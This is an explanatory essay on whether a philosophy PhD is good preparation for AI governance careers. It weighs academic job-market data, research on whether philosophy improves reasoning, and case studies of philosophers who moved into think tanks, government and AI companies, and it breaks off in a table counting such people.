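# Is a philosophy PhD good preparation for a career in AI governance?

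## What does AI governance work involve, and what does a philosophy PhD train?

AI governance covers the laws, policies, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI, and the research behind them. AI policy is the part that concerns what governments do or should do. AI alignment is a different field, whose researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims and follow the values their developers intend. Some philosophers move between governance and alignment.

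No single degree leads into AI governance, so people with philosophical training often ask whether theirs will do. For example, someone on the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism movement, might have a first degree in philosophy, analyze arguments and write well, and have finished a short course on AI governance, but never have held a research job. They might ask which jobs would help them enter the field, and whether a doctorate would too. The answer depends partly on how far they have got with a PhD. Starting one takes years they could spend on other work, finishing a half-done one takes less time, and someone who already has the degree only has to decide how to use it. In each case it helps to know what people in AI governance and doctoral students in philosophy do day to day.

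### The work

In 2023, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good and now focuses mainly on AI, divided AI governance work into government work, research, industry work, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. The first four matter most to a philosopher, because auditing mostly needs technical skills and international coordination overlaps with government work.

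Researchers at think tanks and nonprofits work out which policies would reduce the largest risks, what each would cost, and whether a legislature could pass it and an agency enforce it. Some do technical studies, such as research on compute governance (control over the chips and computing power that AI needs) or on ways to test models for dangerous abilities. Others forecast how fast AI will develop. *AI policy and strategy research*, by 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose staff began studying export controls, data protection and cybersecurity for AI in 2019, when few policymakers cared. Its researchers later testified to Congress on hardware export controls, and its founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president. This example is a success story, and 80,000 Hours also reports a warning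 from several experts that much AI governance research may prove useless. Even after a government adopts a policy, it is hard to tell whether a given paper made any difference.

In the US Congress, an individual member's staff handle constituents' problems, scheduling and press as well as a portfolio of policy areas, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting of bills. In the agencies, political appointees set direction and career civil servants carry it out. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, ideas are often a smaller bottleneck than implementation, which involves getting the details right, negotiating between agencies and finding wording that holds up. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, and jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan.

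Policy teams at AI companies model threats, propose internal rules to reduce them, and check whether the rules work. They push for practices such as strong information security and red teaming, in which outsiders look for a system's vulnerabilities and dangerous behaviour. They also deal with regulators and make sure the company complies with the law. Advocates try to influence governments and companies from outside. They promote neglected proposals, show lawmakers that the public supports a measure, and explain complicated ideas in plain language. 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy in 2023, but its current list of recommended employers includes the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for state and federal safety laws.

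### Skills for research and skills for government

80,000 Hours emphasizes four skills for policy research: finding important questions that the researcher can make progress on, writing clear and structured prose for the people who need it, making good decisions with limited information, and seeking criticism, especially from people who disagree. Technical projects also require technical skills. Some ease with data is very useful in certain other projects, though many roles don't require it. Prior research experience is the most important qualification, and university coursework and independent projects count.

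The skills 80,000 Hours lists for US government work have little in common with that list. The first is subject expertise, which means understanding how AI systems work, what the current proposals are, and where the technical and political disagreements lie. The second is institutional knowledge, which means knowing which agency does what, who the key staffers are, how a bill passes, and what is possible this month. The third is building relationships. Politicians have no time to master most issues and rely on people they trust, so a staffer has to brief clearly, follow up reliably, and be liked. Someone trying to enter a new area of Washington policy work may need 20 to 30 informational coffee meetings. Success there takes more than having the right ideas, and 80,000 Hours suggests research or technical governance to people who find that culture draining.

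Whether a philosophy PhD is good preparation therefore depends partly on whether someone wants to do research or work in government. A person could have all four research skills and still lack two of the three that government work needs. Company policy teams and advocacy groups probably fall in between, since their staff analyse proposals and also have to persuade colleagues, officials or the public to accept them, but 80,000 Hours has no comparable list of skills for either.

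### What doctoral students in philosophy do

80,000 Hours' *Philosophy academia* estimates that a philosophy PhD in the United States typically takes 5 to 7 years, including a master's degree along the way. In Britain it takes 3 to 4, but departments expect students to arrive with a master's. At the University of Arizona, the average for each graduating class from 2021 to 2024 was between 6.5 and 7 years, near the top of the American range, according to the university's *PhD Placement and Completion Rates of the UArizona Philosophy Department* (2025).

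Students spend most of that time reading and writing by themselves. Philosophers don't often write papers together. A paper commonly takes a year to write, then six months to a few years to get from submission to print. American students usually also teach, for four to ten semesters depending on the programme.

Academic philosophy rewards rigorous papers that defend a novel thesis, preferably on a topic other philosophers find hard and interesting. Defending a conventional view, supporting someone else's project or applying existing work earns less prestige, even where it would do more good. These incentives conflict with the needs of policy work. A think-tank researcher can do the job well by showing that a dull existing proposal is workable and explaining how to enforce it, but a doctoral student would struggle to publish the same work in a leading philosophy journal.

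The degree still prepares people fairly well for the skills on the research list. Doctoral students spend years choosing their own questions, drawing distinctions, finding the premise an argument depends on, and redrafting after criticism. They are also used to colloquia where people from all areas of philosophy raise objections, which is close to what 80,000 Hours means by seeking feedback from those who disagree. The third skill is a weaker match, because philosophers are used to ill-defined questions but rarely have to settle one within days for a committee vote.

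Philosophy students get little practice in other parts of the work. Unless the dissertation calls for it, they don't have to clean a dataset, read a statute, draft a regulation or brief an official. Teaching is the closest they come to briefing, since it means explaining hard material to people who don't know it, but it doesn't involve writing short memos that people use to make decisions. Students also do little teamwork, whereas 80,000 Hours describes government policy work as highly collaborative, among colleagues with different worldviews and styles of thinking. However, some subfields of philosophy require strong quantitative reasoning, and a student working on the philosophy of AI may learn a good deal about how the systems work.

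### The odds of an academic career

Most people start a philosophy PhD hoping to become philosophers, and 80,000 Hours has estimated how often they succeed. William MacAskill, a philosopher, drafted the estimate in 2015, and Arden Koehler, then a graduate student at New York University, revised it in 2019. They estimated the chance of becoming a successful researcher whose work turns out to be useful, through one of fifteen leading programmes. The table shows this chance for people at three different points, calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step.

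| Step | Chance of passing it | From application | From admission | From graduation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to a top programme | 7% | 7% | – | – |
| Completing the PhD | 75% | 5.3% | 75% | – |
| Permanent post at a research-focused university | about 30% | 1.6% | 22.5% | 30% |
| Staying in the profession and doing useful research | 75% | 1.2% | 17% | 22.5% |

80,000 Hours' own headline figures are a 1–2% chance at the point of application and just over 20% after admission. The first fits. Its footnote arrives at "close to 1%" and then adjusts upward, because some people do very successful research after training at, or while working at, universities outside the top group. The second figure is higher than the 17% in the table. The same upward adjustment would close the gap if it were worth about a fifth, but 80,000 Hours puts no number on it. Another possibility is that the 20%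 leaves out the last step and gives only the chance of landing the post, which comes to 22.5%. Either way the difference is small beside the uncertainty in the inputs. The completion rate comes from a handful of programmes, and the final 75% is a guess. (Arizona, which is not among the fifteen, reports that 81.6% of the students it has admitted since 2010 have either finished or are still enrolled.)

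The job figure of nearly 30% is the oldest number in the calculation. It uses placement data from 2012 to 2016 from Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis (APDA), a project that tracks what happens to philosophy PhDs. *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords* (Jennings, 2026) gives newer APDA figures for 6,314 people who graduated between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 40% had permanent academic jobs, 34% had temporary ones, 17% had jobs outside academia, and the rest could not be traced. Prospects have not obviously worsened, since 34% of graduates from the latest five years had permanent academic jobs, compared with 30% of the equivalent group in 2022. Some programmes do far better than average, such as the University of Southern California at 72% and New York University at 65%.

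These rates look much better than 80,000 Hours' estimate, but they include permanent jobs that are mostly teaching. Zhao's *Prestige, Career Paths, and Job Satisfaction Among Recent Philosophy PhDs* allows a closer check. It covers people who graduated in 2015 or later and whose employment APDA could trace. Of 1,552 graduates of top-20 programmes, 623 (about 40%) held tenure-track or equivalent jobs, but only 146 (about 9% of all 1,552) held them at a department ranked in the top 50. Many unranked departments also give their staff time for research, so the true share in research posts lies somewhere between 9% and 40%. The estimate of nearly 30% is still believable, though perhaps generous.

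The odds are poor because there are far fewer jobs than graduates. Across the two annual hiring seasons, philosopher Charles Lassiter counted an average of 217 advertised tenure-track jobs a year over about a decade (*secondary job cycle january june 2024*). The programmes APDA covers produce well over 500 graduates a year. Graduates who miss out often apply again, which adds to the competition. Lassiter (2025), in *how many people applied for jobs in Fall 2024*, found an average of 137.5 applicants per job, based on replies from 72 of 229 search committees. American departments are also shrinking. They hired 410 permanent faculty for 2023–24 after losing an average of 620 a year over the previous two years, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Philosophy Departments*.

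AI is the one promising area in the academic philosophy job market. Lassiter (2026), in *AI and jobs in academic philosophy*, estimates that the share of philosophy job advertisements mentioning AI or a related term rose from roughly 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025, though each year's figure could be off by about a tenth of its value. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, reported that more than a dozen departments were looking for tenure-track philosophers of AI in autumn 2026. One head of department told her he had never seen a single area dominate hiring so much, and he thought the reason was that administrators will approve posts that involve AI. A student who starts a PhD now will reach the job market in the early 2030s, and nobody knows whether the enthusiasm will last. The posts are also for philosophers of AI, who may work on minds or knowledge and not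 on governance at all.

These figures are all odds of an academic career. They are a reason not to start a PhD counting on a professorship, and 80,000 Hours uses them that way, alongside its low opinion of how well the degree transfers to other careers. They do not measure the chance of getting a job in AI governance, and neither do APDA's figures for work outside universities, which have no separate count for AI policy. In APDA's figures, education is the largest sector, technology is second and government is near the bottom. These figures also do not show how many graduates tried to leave academia. In the 2025 survey that Zhao analysed, 961 people preferred academic employment and 66 preferred something else, although some may have been endorsing the job they already had. Those who had left academia were about as satisfied with their work as those who stayed, but only 91 respondents worked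 outside academia.

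## Do a philosopher's skills and credential carry over?

80,000 Hours considers the skills and credential from a philosophy PhD weak career capital (the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that improve a person's later options) for people who leave academia. It grants that the PhD builds clear writing, reasoning and communication, which are useful in many jobs, and that the degree is a strong general signal of aptitude and dedication, because good programmes are hard to enter and finish. But students spend much of their time on things that only academic philosophers need to know, and their credential and contacts lose much of their value once they leave. People who finished a philosophy PhD and then took other careers don't often seem to think it was the best use of those years.

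80,000 Hours rates the philosophy PhD poorly compared with the other options open to people who could enter a top programme. Those options are good, since prospective philosophy PhD students score higher than those in any other field on the verbal and writing parts of the GRE, the American graduate admissions test. Because the rating is comparative, it is consistent with 80,000 Hours naming AI policy as one of the most promising careers for people with the degree to move into. They may do well there because of abilities they had before they started the PhD. 80,000 Hours also suggests policy careers to people who haven't started one, because anyone with the verbal skills to succeed in philosophy could probably succeed in many policy jobs too.

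Someone torn between policy and philosophy risks less by trying policy first. A few years of other work don't generally hurt a PhD application, but academic hiring committees distrust candidates who finished their PhD years ago and haven't published recently.

William MacAskill and Arden Koehler based this review on desktop research, conventional wisdom in the field and personal experience, and 80,000 Hours labels it a shallow investigation. It is informed opinion, mostly from people inside philosophy, and its last revision was in 2019, well before the recent rush to hire philosophers of AI.

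### Disentanglement research

The strongest argument that AI governance needs philosophers' skills goes back to Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn then managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and had been its main recruiter for over a year. He thought the field was short of what he called disentanglement research, clarifying questions in an area whose concepts and methods are not yet settled so that others can study them.

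In an example Ben Garfinkel supplied for the post, researchers disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive gradually, as industrial technology did, or in a sudden jump. They had trouble stating the disagreement because terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) were vague. A good classification of the possible scenarios would let them say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. Flynn believed that most concrete policy work had to wait for this kind of research. Nobody could yet say whether a government should set up a national AI lab or impose strict liability for AI accidents, and a bad early law is hard to reverse. A little progress on the tangled questions could create work for dozens or hundreds of other researchers.

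Much of this sounds like a philosopher's job. Flynn's model of a good disentangler was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When a reader asked which existing discipline came closest, someone answered "really well done analytic philosophy", the tradition that prizes precise concepts and explicit arguments. The same reply mentioned mathematicians, theoretical physicists and the economist Ronald Coase, so philosophers would compete with people from other fields for this work.

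Flynn was less encouraging about training. He described disentanglement as a rare aptitude, a bit like an aptitude for languages, that doesn't necessarily go with other talents or expertise. He had no idea what made people good at it, and the only reliable sign he knew of was having already done it well. If he was right, a philosophy PhD is good evidence of the aptitude only when the dissertation cleared up a confused area. Many dissertations instead add an argument to a debate whose terms are already settled.

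Flynn also listed the expertise the field wanted: Chinese language and politics, international relations, senior policy experience, forecasting, quantitative social science, and law, but not philosophy. The omission is less significant than it looks because the list covers knowledge wanted in addition to disentanglement, but Flynn evidently didn't think a background in philosophy was worth asking for by name. He advised people unsure of their ability to pick a messy question and try to make progress on it, which takes far less time than a doctorate.

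The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", so it can't be taken as Flynn's current view. His claim that policy work had to wait also looks doubtful in hindsight, because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology started work on export controls only two years after the post, without waiting for the strategic questions to be resolved.

A commenter on the post raised the deeper objection that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that people may understand such complex organisations better by working in them than by theorising from above. The commenter, who knew the medical establishment from experience, expected that ten clever outsiders who drew up a neat set of hypotheses about it would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. If AI strategy is similar, it mainly needs people with years of experience in the relevant institutions.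 A philosophy PhD doesn't provide that experience and postpones the chance to get it.

This objection holds for some questions but not others. Someone who knows an agency well can say whether it could enforce a rule. But that knowledge won't settle what should count as losing control of an AI system, or how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Such questions remain, and in its current advice on policy research, 80,000 Hours still describes many of the field's most important questions as "not yet well-defined". MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) calls for work on neglected topics such as the welfare and character of AI systems and the concentration of human power. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American public policy research nonprofit RAND, tries to turn a polarised argument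 into concrete strategies.

However, Flynn wanted people who could remove the lack of clarity, while 80,000 Hours wants researchers who can make good decisions in spite of it. A philosopher who shows that a question is confused but declines to recommend anything has done only part of the job.

### Does studying philosophy improve reasoning?

80,000 Hours also doubted that philosophy improves critical thinking more than other subjects do, because it found no good evidence. Philosophy students may reason well because good reasoners choose the subject, and this selection effect makes it hard to tell how much studying philosophy helps.

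Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, tried to separate the two explanations using surveys of 649,511 American undergraduates at 804 colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students took one survey at the start of their first year and another at the end of their last. They reported their scores on the SAT, which they took before college, and on the GRE and the LSAT (the law school admission test) if they had taken them. Later cohorts also rated themselves on "Habits of Mind", a scale that covers curiosity and intellectual rigour, and on "Pluralistic Orientation", which is close to a measure of open-mindedness.

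A student whose SAT verbal score was one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. To remove this selection effect, Prinzing and Vazquez compared final-year students after adjusting for their starting points, using SAT scores for the tests and first-year answers for the scales.

| Measure | Philosophy majors compared with others, after adjustment | Difference in standard deviations | Rank of philosophy among majors |
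|---|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 573 against 540, out of 800 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 against 155, out of 180 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE quantitative | No significant difference | – | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | Higher | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | Higher | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The verbal difference is the largest, at 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average philosophy major ahead of about 68% of other students with similar SAT scores. The results held up when Prinzing and Vazquez used a second method that also took account of factors such as family income, parents' education and political views. They found no sign that only the best philosophy students sit the GRE and LSAT.

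Their adjustment can't remove every difference, though. They acknowledge that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy majors might already have been better at logic when they started college. Commenters on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, raised other problems with *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers*. One pointed out that if future philosophy majors put little effort into the SAT and more into the GRE, they would seem to have improved without learning anything. Another found the verbal result convincing but worried about the self-ratings, since philosophy students know they are supposed to welcome challenges to their views. Michael Prinzing replied that having data from both ends of college makes the study much stronger than a simple comparison of majors. The American Philosophical Association, the discipline's professional body, has an interest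 in the result and supported the research with a grant, as Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclosed in a summary for general readers.

The study is decent evidence that an undergraduate philosophy degree improves verbal reasoning and perhaps logical reasoning, but it provides little evidence about a PhD. Most people who start a philosophy doctorate have already studied the subject for years and had whatever benefit the major provides, and nobody knows how much another six years would add. The study also compares philosophy majors with other majors, while a prospective doctoral student needs to know how philosophers compare with people who spent the same six years on a law degree or a job in government. Finally, a high GRE score doesn't show that someone can write a useful policy memo on a topic such as chip exports.

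Prinzing and Vazquez's earlier paper, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024), includes people with doctorates. They reanalysed a survey of 678 adults, recruited partly through philosophy blogs. Respondents had taken short tests of logic and of reflection (the habit of checking a tempting first answer) and rated their own open-mindedness. Among people with bachelor's or master's degrees, those who had studied philosophy did much better on the two tests and rated themselves as more open-minded. Among people with doctorates or professional degrees, there was no difference between philosophers and others, such as doctors and lawyers.

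Both groups scored close to the maximum, so the tests were too easy to show whether the doctorates are equally good training. But the finding undercuts any claim that philosophy PhDs are measurably better reasoners than the lawyers they might compete with for a job.

The 2024 paper also found that 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina gave more correct answers on a reflection test than American adults with graduate degrees. The students had hardly begun to study philosophy, so selection probably explains most of philosophers' lead on that trait. The paper also reports a review of 52 earlier studies, which did not find that philosophy courses improve critical thinking more than other courses, but did find substantial gains from argument mapping (drawing diagrams of how claims support one another). Argument mapping takes a semester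 to learn and doesn't require a doctorate, though later studies of it had mixed results, and students who already reason well may not benefit.

### An example of philosophy applied to AI strategy

To see what a trained philosopher would contribute to a policy problem, it helps to look at a piece of work, because general tests of reasoning can't show this. Beba Cibralic, a RAND researcher, has a philosophy PhD and a master's in China studies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Beba Cibralic*. In *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026), Cibralic applies a distinction drawn by the philosopher Thomas Nagel to American AI strategy.

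Nagel divided reasons for action into two kinds. An agent-neutral reason can be stated without mentioning the person who has it. For example, everyone has a reason to reduce suffering because suffering is bad. An agent-relative reason depends on who the person is, as when a parent has a duty to feed their own child. Nagel thought that both kinds are legitimate and that reasoning can't remove the tension between them.

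Cibralic argues that AI creates a tension between two duties of national leaders. An American president, for example, has an agent-relative duty to protect Americans, but also an agent-neutral duty to prevent the grave harm that advanced AI could do to people everywhere. In her view, the risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm limits which strategies are permissible, and leaders may pursue national advantage only within that limit, rather than balancing it against global safety.

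An example with invented numbers shows how balancing national advantage against global risk can lead to a different choice than limiting the risk. Suppose a government can choose a fast strategy, worth 10 points of national advantage with a 3% chance of global catastrophe, or a careful one, worth 7 points with a 0.5% chance. If the government subtracts one point for each percentage point of risk, the fast strategy scores higher, by 7 to 6.5. If it subtracts two points, the careful strategy scores higher, by 6 to 4. But if the fast strategy's advantage doubles to 20 points, it leads again, by 14 to 6. When a government balances the two, a large enough national benefit can always justify more risk for the whole world. A 1% limit on risk rules out the fast strategy however large its benefit.

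Cibralic makes a real contribution by showing that "balancing national interest against safety", which sounds like common sense, includes a controversial assumption about what a government may trade away. An adviser who accepts her argument can oppose the fast strategy without having to show that it is bad for Americans.

A policymaker would still need much more. Nagel's distinction classifies reasons but doesn't rank them, so putting catastrophic risk first requires a further moral premise, which a critic could reject. Someone also has to choose the limit, and the conclusion in the example depends on its being 1% rather than 4%. The policymaker would also need to know how likely a catastrophe is under each strategy, what rival countries would do, and which laws would reduce the risk. If a rival would press ahead anyway, even the careful strategy might exceed the limit, and the rule would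 leave the government with no permissible option.

Other RAND researchers work on some of these gaps with other methods. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts on AI technology and policy which measures would help. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing strategy documents, described six basic types of strategy, and identified "no-regret" steps to start with.

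Cibralic does empirical research too. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) studies how businesses and civil society can help manage AI risks. It draws on a literature review, interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises (simulations in which participants talk through a scenario). Few philosophy programmes teach those methods. Someone who could write only non-empirical papers would probably be useful to a think tank, but only as part of a team and on a narrow range of projects.

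### Who finds the degree credible?

Philosophers can benefit from their skills only if they get the chance to use them. The PhD affects whether they get that chance, and how much it matters depends on the audience.

Researchers are probably the easiest people to convince that a philosopher's skills and credential carry over. 80,000 Hours says that some policy research roles require a master's or a PhD, and that an advanced degree can help even where it isn't required. On the EA Forum, supporters of philosophers argue that they make especially good generalist researchers. They say success in philosophy depends less on deep specialised knowledge than success in other fields does, and more on reasoning that applies to any subject. Philosophers are used to questioning accepted views and to reading work from other disciplines, and many are better at mathematics than their reputation suggests.

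This conflicts with 80,000 Hours' complaint that much of the training is too specialised to transfer, and neither side has much data. The claim about mathematics, for example, rests on anecdotes from American departments. The answer probably varies with the dissertation. Someone who wrote on decision-making under uncertainty has more to offer a think tank than someone who wrote on the metaphysics of holes. Researchers can also judge an applicant's work directly. 80,000 Hours recommends publishing analyses of AI policy on a blog and asking researchers for comments, and a few good analyses might persuade a think tank more than the degree does.

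AI companies have given philosophers a lot of publicity. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) collects examples from companies, consultancies, nonprofits and government regulation. Some press coverage describes a new career path for people trained in philosophy, but Kagan argues in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake* that the picture is more complicated and less clear. A philosopher hired to think about how a company's models should behave may never work on governance, so these jobs don't show that company policy teams value the degree.

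Companies also seem to want more than philosophy. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* calls it crucial for philosophers to understand AI, and promotes the university's nine-week summer programme for graduate students in ethics and philosophy of science. Northeastern has an interest in recruiting for the programme, but the advice is sound, because a philosopher who doesn't know how a language model is trained will struggle to persuade the engineers who train it.

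Officials are the hardest audience to judge. Another argument on the EA Forum is that AI regulators suffer from a lack of philosophers. On this view, engineers and economists ask what a system can do and what it is worth, but nobody asks which decisions a machine should make or who is responsible for its mistakes. Meanwhile, companies hire philosophers and settle such questions in their own interest. The proposed remedy is to give experts in ethics and philosophy seats on regulatory bodies, with the same say as technical experts.

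The worry about companies is reasonable, but the picture of government is exaggerated. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring and sets stricter rules for AI systems used in hiring and lending, so its drafters clearly thought about what machines should be allowed to decide. Lawyers and elected politicians routinely deal with questions of responsibility without a philosophy degree. Even if regulators ought to employ more philosophers, they may not want to, and someone choosing a degree has to plan around the jobs that exist.

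A PhD can still help a philosopher get a policy job. Many of the fellowships that place people in these jobs require an advanced degree, and a philosophy doctorate may meet the requirement for some of them, depending on the fields they accept. Once in the job, a philosopher has to win officials' trust like everyone else.

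## How have philosophers got into AI governance?

Philosophers have entered AI governance through think tanks, government, philanthropy and AI companies. Most of the people described below seem to have got in because of something besides the doctorate, such as policy experience, a second degree or contacts. But biographies rarely explain why an employer made an offer, so much of this is inference from the order in which people did things.

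### Policy experience alongside the doctorate

Beba Cibralic, the RAND researcher who applied Nagel's distinction to AI strategy, was doing policy work well before she finished her PhD. She studied philosophy and political science as an undergraduate, took a master's in China studies at Peking University, and then started a philosophy doctorate at Georgetown University. During the doctorate, she spent a semester as an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By then she had also done policy research at institutes in Sydney and Copenhagen and held a fellowship on cyber cooperation and international law, according to her CSET profile. Before joining RAND, she also worked on projects with the Center for Democracy and Technology, was a responsible AI lead at JPMorgan Chase, and was a visiting scholar at Cambridge, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

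The PhD may have helped her get into CSET simply by putting her at the right university. But she worked on its CyberAI project, for which her cyber fellowship was more obvious preparation than studying philosophy.

Benjamin Boudreaux has a philosophy PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in foreign service from Georgetown. He was a diplomat in the State Department's cyber policy office before he joined RAND, where he studies AI governance, catastrophic risks and surveillance, according to Poynter's *Benjamin Boudreaux*. The master's is the natural qualification for a diplomat, and his years in government gave him institutional knowledge that a philosophy department can't teach. The doctorate probably matters more now, since he also teaches ethics at RAND's graduate school.

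### Askell, Beckstead and Titus

Amanda Askell's thesis at New York University was on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in a universe that may contain infinitely many people. The topic has no direct bearing on AI policy. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published an interview with her, recorded just after she defended the thesis, as episode #42 of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

She was unsure whether she would do the PhD again. It had taken six and a half years, on top of a two-year master's, and nearly everything in it prepared her for an academic job. She thought philosophy was very good for learning to analyse arguments and clarify concepts, but suspected there were more efficient ways. By the end she was getting diminishing returns, because going from good to excellent in one narrow area is much slower than learning a new one. She also found the degree hard to explain, because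 a philosophy PhD might mean work on free will, neuroscience or physics, so she sometimes told people that her research bordered on economics. She said this before she knew how her career would turn out, and she might judge the degree differently today.

Askell had already started moving her research towards AI ethics and policy. She was inclined not to apply for academic jobs that autumn, which felt risky to her because philosophy departments tend to count a gap in an academic career against applicants. She also argued that a think tank could offer more freedom than a university, because junior academics have to write what the top journals will publish.

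Within about six months Askell was on OpenAI's policy team. 80,000 Hours' *#54* is an interview with her and two colleagues, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, from the day in February 2019 when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. She wrote a paper with Brundage and Gillian Hadfield on cooperation in responsible AI development, according to Girl Geek X's *Amanda Askell*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell* lists a talk she gave in April 2019 on whether competition could lead AI companies to cut corners on safety.

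None of these accounts explains why OpenAI hired Askell. Her fields included decision theory, which is useful for thinking about competition and cooperation. She also writes in *About Me* that she had been involved in effective altruism since around 2010, so she may have had helpful contacts. Part of her job at OpenAI was already alignment research, on a method in which AI systems debate each other to help a human judge them. She then moved to Anthropic. According to Lawfare, she leads the team responsible for the personality of its AI model, Claude, and is the primary author of Claude's constitution, a document of more than 20,000 words on the model's values. So the best-known philosopher in AI started in governance but has since left it for alignment.

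Nick Beckstead took much longer to reach policy work. After a first degree in mathematics and philosophy and a philosophy PhD at Rutgers University, he became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Carrick Flynn later recruited. In 2014 he became an early employee of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, where he worked on grants in areas including science and machine learning. He later ran another grantmaker, the Future Fund, and was policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He is now chief executive of the Secure AI Project, which he co-founded to campaign for AI safety laws. His doctorate probably helped most with getting the first job, since a philosopher ran the institute. By the time he led policy work, he had spent years judging other people's projects and meeting the people behind them.

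Lisa Titus earned a PhD at Rutgers, held a postdoctoral post at New York University and won tenure at the University of Pennsylvania. She is now an AI policy manager at Meta, according to philosophers who commented on Daily Nous' list of colleagues working in AI. They mention no policy job in between, which makes hers the clearest case of a move straight from philosophy into governance. But they wrote only a few lines and don't explain why Meta hired her. Few graduates could follow her route, since most never get tenure at a leading university.

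The same comments mention a more junior example, Dylan White, who took a PhD in AI ethics at the University of Guelph and now leads AI strategy and governance for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province. White's supervisor has since helped develop a master's programme in AI ethics explicitly to place graduates in similar jobs. If the programme succeeds, it will be evidence that people can get those jobs without a doctorate.

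### How the Future of Humanity Institute hired Robert Long

Robert Long joined the Future of Humanity Institute in October 2020 to work on AI consciousness, not governance. His case is useful because much is known about how he got the job, and the institute also recruited governance researchers.

Long started a philosophy PhD at New York University in 2015. The next summer he wanted to attend an effective altruism conference in California. A university research centre would pay for the trip if he presented something, so he hastily put together a poster. At the conference he met an organiser, which he thinks led to a summer fellowship in Oxford two years later. The fellows shared an office and a kitchen with the Future of Humanity Institute, where he met Katja Grace and Ryan Carey. Grace gave him a summer research job at AI Impacts, the project she had founded, and Carey encouraged him to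 apply to the institute.

The application involved a research proposal, a writing sample, two references, a timed test of two or three hours, and two rounds of interviews. The selection committee wasn't especially excited by his proposal but liked his writing sample more. It was a paper on how to measure fairness in machine learning, which he had written during the PhD and kept revising for months after he was tired of it. People later told him that its clarity had helped, and it also led to an invitation to comment at a workshop on AI governance. The committee also liked that he ran a reading group on philosophy and AI, which he thinks may have counted for as much as his official research.

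Long started the job full-time while still writing his dissertation, so he didn't need the degree itself. But being a doctoral student gave him the travel money, the time to write the paper, the reading group, and a reference from his supervisor David Chalmers, one of the world's best-known philosophers of mind. The contacts came from effective altruism, and Long isn't sure he would have applied without Carey's encouragement.

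### Getting there without a philosophy PhD

Su Cizem decided against a philosophy PhD. She finished a philosophy degree in 2022 and had been considering a doctorate in the philosophy of mind, which she expected to take about six years. Then an applied ethics class introduced her to Peter Singer's argument that people who can help others may be obliged to do so, and she could no longer justify the time. She took a job at a Dutch company that gives its profits away, learned about AI safety through an effective altruism course, and started reading everything she could find on it. She soon came to papers whose experiments she couldn't follow.

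She therefore spent her savings on a one-year master's in AI and ethics at Northeastern University London, which included machine learning and coding. It covered little AI safety, so she took a part-time online course on that at the same time. During the master's, the university gave her a research job on cyber governance in the United States, China and other countries. She had no training in international relations, but the project needed somebody who understood AI. Next she advised on AI at informal talks on biosecurity between former officials from several countries. She was horrified to find that even when everyone agreed on the danger, their countries' policies kept them from responding together, which convinced her to work on governance.

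Cizem then joined a French organisation that was helping with the Paris AI summit of February 2025. She is now an analyst at The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on international AI governance. If she had started a six-year PhD in 2022, she would finish in 2028.

Her master's took one year and included the technical training that got her the first research job. A PhD in AI governance can lack that training. One Daily Nous reader, who was about to complete a PhD in AI ethics and governance, wanted to work at an AI company but found that most of the advertised positions required hands-on programming. This is one person's impression of one kind of employer, and many policy research jobs elsewhere don't involve programming. But it suggests that a dissertation on AI governance may not qualify someone for governance jobs at AI companies.

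### What the philosophers at AI companies do

Most of the publicity about philosophers and AI in 2026 was about AI companies. In WEKU's radio interview *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), Benjamin Sutherland of The Economist said that philosophers' training in logic can help developers build models that reason better, and that philosophers can help make models safer. He thought safety was the bigger reason for the hiring, but he couldn't get good figures on how many philosophers the companies had hired. Times Higher Education's *The AI era is exactly the wrong time*, which defends philosophy departments against closure, concedes that the hiring may not be "a mass hiring wave".

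The Daily Nous list is the closest thing to a count. The site published it in March 2026 and updated it in July, and readers added many names. The table sorts 24 people from the post and the comments, leaving out lawyers, part-time consultants, people whose AI jobs have ended, and people who build AI.

| Work | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy or governance | Beba Cibralic and Benjamin Boudreaux (RAND), Lisa Titus (Meta), Dylan White (Newfoundland and Labrador) | 4 |
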